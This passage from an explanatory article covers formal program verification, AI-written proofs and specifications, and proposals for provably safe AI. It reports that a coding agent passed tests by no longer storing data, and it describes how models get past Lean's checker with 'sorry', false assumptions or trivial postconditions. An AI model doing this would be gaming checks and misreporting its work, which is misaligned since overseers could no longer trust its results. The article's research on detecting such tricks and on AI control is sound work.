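For a number, the claim is the definition of Push. For Sum(a, b), by the induction hypothesis for a, running the code for a puts value(a) on the list and leaves the code for b, followed by Plus, still to run. By the hypothesis for b, running that code puts value(b) in front of value(a), and Plus then replaces the two with their sum. As with the accumulator in rev, the proof works because the claim covers every p and s.

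This theorem removes the function `code` from the trusted base but adds the three equations for `run`, which describe the machine. If addition on the real machine wraps round, the last equation is false, which is the same problem as in binary search.

CakeML applies the same idea to a full programming language. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented it in 2014 as a compiler for a dialect of ML, with a proof that its machine code behaves as the source program prescribes. Since the compiler is a function defined inside the prover HOL4, they could apply it to its own source code by logical steps alone. This produced machine code for the compiler and a theorem that this code is correct, so they did not have to trust any other compiler. The theorem allows the machine code to stop early if it runs out of memory. A proof that the source program terminates therefore guarantees an answer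 only if there is enough memory. In 2020, the project added a formal account of the space that programs use, so that some programs can be proved never to run out of memory.

Jared Davis built Milawa, a prover in the style of Boyer and Moore's, in layers. A small core checks every step of a proof. Davis used the core to prove that a more powerful checker accepts only formulas the core could prove, then used that checker to justify a still more powerful one, and so on. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because each step shows only that the new checker proves nothing beyond the core's theorems, not that the core is consistent. In HOL4, which has a stronger logic, Myreen and Davis then proved that the core accepts only true statements when it runs on Jitawa, a Lisp runtime that Myreen had verified down to the machine code. Candle, built with CakeML, is a similarly verified version of HOL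 Light.

Since October 2026, Lean has also come with a verified kernel. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction. The proof, which Lean's official kernel checked, assumes that this set theory is itself consistent. Con-leche is fast enough for everyday use. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

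Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the faults in text-cutting and memory allocation occurred. Breitner therefore used AI to translate Con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed. Other projects replace the compiler with something simpler. SampCert generates the random noise that Amazon uses to protect personal data. Its trusted base contains a purpose-built program for extracting code instead of Lean's compiler, according to a set of slides (Lean, 2026).

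### Fetzer's objection

However far such proofs extend, they end at a description of a machine. In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that this makes it impossible for proof to guarantee what a computer will do. The argument has three steps:

1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain premises. It does not show that the premises are true of anything physical.
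2. The claim that a particular computer will produce a particular output is a claim about causes and effects in a physical object.
3. People can learn about causes and effects only from observation, and observation never makes a general claim certain.

Fetzer accepted that one can prove facts about an abstract machine, because its axioms are true by definition. He complained that "program" can mean either a mathematical object or something that drives a physical machine, and that advocates of verification moved from one meaning to the other.

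Ten computer scientists replied to the article in an angry letter to the journal. They objected that Fetzer was attacking a claim nobody had made, since people who verify programs know that their proofs are about models of machines. The logician Jon Barwise took the argument more seriously, but pointed out that it applies to all applied mathematics. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand is also a proof about a model, and it is useful if the model fits the bridge well enough.

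The argument is correct, but how much it matters in practice depends on how often its premises fail. Two hardware faults show that proofs can catch some of these failures but not others. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 when it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, because its designers had left entries out of a table. A proof about the design could have caught this mistake, and AMD soon afterwards had its own division algorithm verified with ACL2. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same row of a memory chip can change the contents of neighbouring rows. They produced the effect in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. No proof about the logical design would have revealed this fault, because the design does not describe how charge leaks between cells.

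Fetzer's point means that someone has to check the premises by observation. Andrews and Zhang did this for CPython by running each Lean translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they tried to prove anything about it. The point does not favour testing over proof. The claim that a computer will behave tomorrow as it did in today's tests is also a claim about a physical object, and a proof at least covers the inputs that nobody tried.

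## AI-written programs and proposals for provable safety

Reviewers tend to read a careful colleague's code less closely than a stranger's. They have no such basis for trusting code from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and these models write code faster than people can read it. Tests alone may not catch errors in this code. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls that a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself) made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests.

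A proof checker gives the same result whether a logician or a language model wrote the proof. A language model can therefore supply the program, the measure, the lemmas and the induction formula, and a bad guess only wastes time. People still have to read the specification and decide whether to rely on the trusted base. For insertion sort, the specification is a few lines that define "sorted" and "rearrangement", however long the proof is.

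Someone must also check that the theorem is still the intended one. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, screened the output of language models for several ways of getting past the checker. A model can write "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unfinished proof, or assume "false", from which everything follows. It can also replace the property required of the program's output with "true". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a similar warning about mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. AI-written Lean must pass some tests before "checked in Lean" means much, and nobody had yet run them systematically on these papers.

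The trusted base depends on the tool. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. In both, the programmer writes a contract, consisting of a precondition and a postcondition, and an SMT solver tries to prove that the program meets it. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) notes that anyone can re-check a Lean proof from the file alone, but a pass from Verus is a solver's result that nobody can re-check outside Verus.

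### When people supply the specification

In the task that Bursuc and colleagues call vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on most of those that passed quality checks. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

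| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The paper's headline rates are those in the last column, which no single model reached.

One family of 62 tasks concerns large numbers. A typical task stores numbers as lists of binary digits, with the lowest digit first:

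```
value(Nil)        = 0
value(Cons(x, t)) = x + 2 × value(t)
```

For any lists u and v of 0s and 1s, add(u, v) must be another such list, and value(add(u, v)) must equal value(u) + value(v). The usual program carries a 1 from one position to the next, so the induction hypothesis must cover both values of the carry, just as the proof about rev had to cover every accumulator. Even with ten attempts each, the nine models together solved only 48 per cent of this family in Dafny, 13 per cent in Lean and 5 per cent in Verus.

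Newer systems do much better. *VERINA* (2025) is a set of 189 Lean tasks that cover code, specifications and proofs. *Eureka* (2026) compares published results on VERINA's proof tasks. General-purpose models solved 10.6 to 19.6 per cent of them, even when one success in 128 attempts was enough. Four agent systems, which revise their work in response to Lean's messages, each solved at least 84.7 per cent. The models and budgets also differed, so the feedback may not explain the whole gap.

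Li and Wang (2026), in *AutoSpec*, tested eight AI agents on proof-writing alone. They translated 159 Rust programs into Lean with an automatic tool and wrote the specifications by hand. Seven of the agents could use their tools up to 100 times per program, and the eighth up to 400 times. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0 per cent of the programs correct, GPT-6 Sol 18.9 per cent, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 3.8 per cent. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 89 per cent of the smaller programs and half of the larger ones. In its successful proofs, the largest tenth of the theorems contained almost half of the proof steps. Judging by their names, most of these theorems concerned loops, recursion and invariants, so induction still required much of the work.

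These proofs concern an idealised version of each program. Li and Wang replaced Rust's floating-point numbers with exact ones, and many of its machine integers with integers of unlimited size. A proof can therefore miss an overflow like the one in binary search. Most specifications also omit running time. *P³* (2026) reports that agents sometimes met the specifications in VERINA with impractical programs, such as ones that take exponential time.

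Some benchmarks are now too easy to separate the best systems. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of the 100 tasks tested from VeriSoftBench, a collection of 500 software proofs in Lean. *Vero* (2026) uses whole software repositories and gives credit only if the agent proves every specification in the task. Easy specifications can inflate a partial score, and a missing proof may mean that the program is wrong.

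Outside benchmarks, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts its size at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they do depend on the description of the processor being correct. A library with these security properties may still compute wrong answers.

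### When the model writes the specification

Most programming work starts from a request in English, which someone has to turn into a formula. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this step matters, using 500 real bug reports from software projects, each with a known repair and hidden tests. An automated pipeline used the known repair to build a formal specification for each report.

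Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0 per cent of the reports. Other language models then searched for inputs on which its repairs behaved differently from the known repairs. Only 58.2 per cent of the reports had a repair that passed the tests and this search. Given the correct specification and a verifier, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 94.0 to 96.2 per cent of the reports, depending on the verifier. About three percentage points of the gain came from learning where in the code to make the repair.

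When the agent had to write the specification itself, it passed the tests on 83.8 to 85.6 per cent of the reports, about the same as with no specification. In a separate trial, a panel of language models accepted only 56 per cent of the specifications that Claude wrote. The panel's verdicts are not proofs, but they partly agreed with the tests. The panel rejected 92 per cent of the specifications from failed repairs and 51 per cent of those from successful ones. The most common fault was covering only part of the required behaviour.

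One of the bug reports shows how such a gap can arise. A plotting program miscalculated the limits of a histogram and cut part of it off. The correct specification requires a box that contains every point of the plot and touches a point on each side. Without the second condition, a box a thousand times too large would satisfy the specification.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, measured how often this happens in contracts that Verus has accepted. They had language models, mostly older ones, write contracts and proofs for 762 tasks. They then examined 7,081 accepted results in three ways:

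- They looked for empty contracts, in which no input satisfies the precondition or every output satisfies the postcondition. Verus could prove that 104 of the contracts, or 1.5 per cent, were empty.
- They tried each contract on concrete inputs and outputs, some of them deliberately wrong. Of the accepted contracts, 23.6 per cent gave the wrong verdict on at least one case.
- They compared each contract with a reference contract. If P and Q are the model's precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ are those of the reference, Verus had to prove that P and P₀ are equivalent and that Q and Q₀ are too.

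Only 42.3 per cent of the contracts passed all three checks. The true share of good contracts may be higher, because a failed proof of equivalence does not show that two contracts differ. A failed proof was the only evidence against 2,083 of the contracts. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36.

A typical weak contract was for a program that returns a shortest list from a collection. The contract required the output to be as short as the shortest list, but not to be in the collection. For the collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it accepts [9].

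A low score can also reflect weak proving rather than weak specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 164 small tasks in Rocq (formerly Coq). They put test inputs and outputs into each specification and asked a model to prove the resulting statements. With a good specification, all the correct cases should be provable and none of the wrong ones. The best model, from late 2025, scored 28 per cent. But even with specifications written by people, the best model proved all the correct cases for only 30 per cent of the tasks.

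### Errors in the reference answers

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 problems. For each one, the model must write a Lean specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden specification written by people. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. At first, no system completed more than one problem.

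Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran newer agents on the same problems, and the best completed 59. The paper also reports errors in 80 of the 161 hidden specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. In 15 cases, the specification required "the input is valid and the output is right" instead of "if the input is valid, then the output is right", so no program could satisfy it when the input was invalid.

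Such errors can even make the proof of equivalence worthless. Let P(f, x) mean that the program f meets the model's specification on input x, and let Q(f, x) mean the same for the hidden specification. The theorem to prove is:

```
for every program f,
P(f, x) for all x   if and only if   Q(f, x) for all x
```

If no program can meet either specification, both sides of the theorem are false for every f, so the theorem is true whatever the specifications were supposed to express. Sosso and colleagues found two proofs of such theorems.

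Two other problems were impossible because they depended on unsolved questions in mathematics. One involved the Collatz sequence, so a full proof would have had to settle whether the 3n + 1 program always halts. The other involved prime numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many.

When the agents worked from their own specifications instead, the best one wrote and proved programs for 96.2 per cent of the problems that remained feasible. This figure counts only specifications that the agent judged valid readings of the English, although Sosso and colleagues inspected these judgements and found them reliable.

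A person can check a specification more easily if it comes with a plain description. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool based on this idea, in which one language model translates the formal contract into English without seeing the original request, and another compares the translation with the request. In one example, the first model described a contract for removing the front item of a list as removing the last item.

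Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 182 defective pairs of request and Dafny contract. All had passed verification, just as the earlier program quick met a weak specification for sorting. The tool caught 94.5 per cent of the defects and accepted 91.7 per cent of the correct pairs. These rates average 93.1 per cent, compared with 84.0 per cent for a single model that was given both texts at once. The advantage disappeared with the strongest model they tried. Because the tool relies on comparison with the request, it also cannot detect a requirement that the person forgot to mention.

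### Proposals for guaranteed safety

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only way for people to control AI systems more capable than themselves. A simple checker can verify a proof even if no person could have found it. They proposed that software should carry proofs of its safety and that hardware should run only software with such proofs. They also hoped that AI could work out what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which people could then verify.

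David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

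The proof may show that the probability of breaking the specification is below some limit, rather than rule out harm completely. The world model has the same role as the axioms for data in earlier sections, so a false assumption in it can make a valid proof misleading.

Induction over data can contribute when an ordinary program stands between the AI system and the world. Suppose an AI system proposes a list of payments, and a small program decides which of them to make within a budget b. All amounts are natural numbers:

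```
pay(Nil, b)        = Nil
pay(Cons(p, t), b) = if p ≤ b then Cons(p, pay(t, b − p))
                     else pay(t, b)
```

The theorem is that the sum of pay(u, b) is at most b, for every list u and every budget b. The proof is by induction on u. If u is Nil, the sum is 0. If u is Cons(p, t) with p ≤ b, the induction hypothesis for the budget b − p gives a sum of at most p + (b − p), which is b. If p > b, the hypothesis for b applies directly. A program that blocks every payment would satisfy this theorem, so one should also prove, by the same induction, that pay(u, b) = u whenever the sum of u is at most b.

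These proofs hold however the AI system chooses its list, so they require no knowledge of how the system works. The same approach suits access controls, message formats and proof checkers. But the theorem does not prevent the AI system from paying a criminal, because one cannot define "criminal" by recursion on lists.

Useful facts about the AI system itself are much harder to prove. A neural network is a program that multiplies and adds billions of numbers, called weights, in a fixed pattern. One can easily prove that each calculation halts, but people want to know whether the network's answers are true and harmless, and nobody has a formula for either. The weights also come from training, so they do not divide into parts with known purposes that one could prove lemmas about. Researchers can prove narrower facts about some networks, such as that small changes to a particular picture never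 change how the network classifies it.

### Objections and replies

The main objection, which concerns the world model, is Fetzer's argument on a larger scale. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. He doubted that, even with such rules, anyone could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world.

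One reply is that a world model can set cautious limits on what might happen instead of describing it completely. To prove that a robot arm never reaches a person behind a line, it may be enough to assume a maximum speed and a maximum braking delay. The proof then covers every motion within those limits, including motions that never occur. This works less well for an AI system that talks to people. A model broad enough to include every way a person might react to advice would also include harmful reactions, so the system could not be proved safe under that model.

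Supporters also say that the limited use of proofs in the past is a poor guide to the future, because AI will be better at mathematics and attackers will be more dangerous. The benchmark results support the claim that AI makes proofs easier to produce, but they provide no evidence that it makes the world easier to describe.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds applied a similar objection to biology, saying that proving the absence of biological harm would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". One could instead prove a narrower property of a machine that makes DNA, for example that it rejects every order containing a sequence from a list of known dangers. Orders and dangerous sequences are both lists of letters, so induction can prove this property. The proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

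Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the use of AI to write verified software but did not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also argued that a plan to build such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Other critics appeal to undecidability. No algorithm can decide for every possible AI system whether it is safe, for much the same reason that none can decide whether every program halts. Proofs about particular systems are still possible. ACL2 rejects some programs that halt, and developers could likewise decline to use AI systems without a safety proof, though they might then have to give up the most capable ones.

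### Funding in 2026

A British public agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and that has since moved towards problems suited to these proofs. In April 2025, nine teams began work on safety guarantees for practical uses of AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In May 2026, the programme narrowed its focus to tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI. ARIA also announced that Nora Ammann has taken over as programme director and that Dalrymple has become a technical advisor.

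ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call to test whether AI can make formal methods useful for cybersecurity. Each team can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build security products, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. AI will verify each product, and a separate team will use AI tools to try to break into it.
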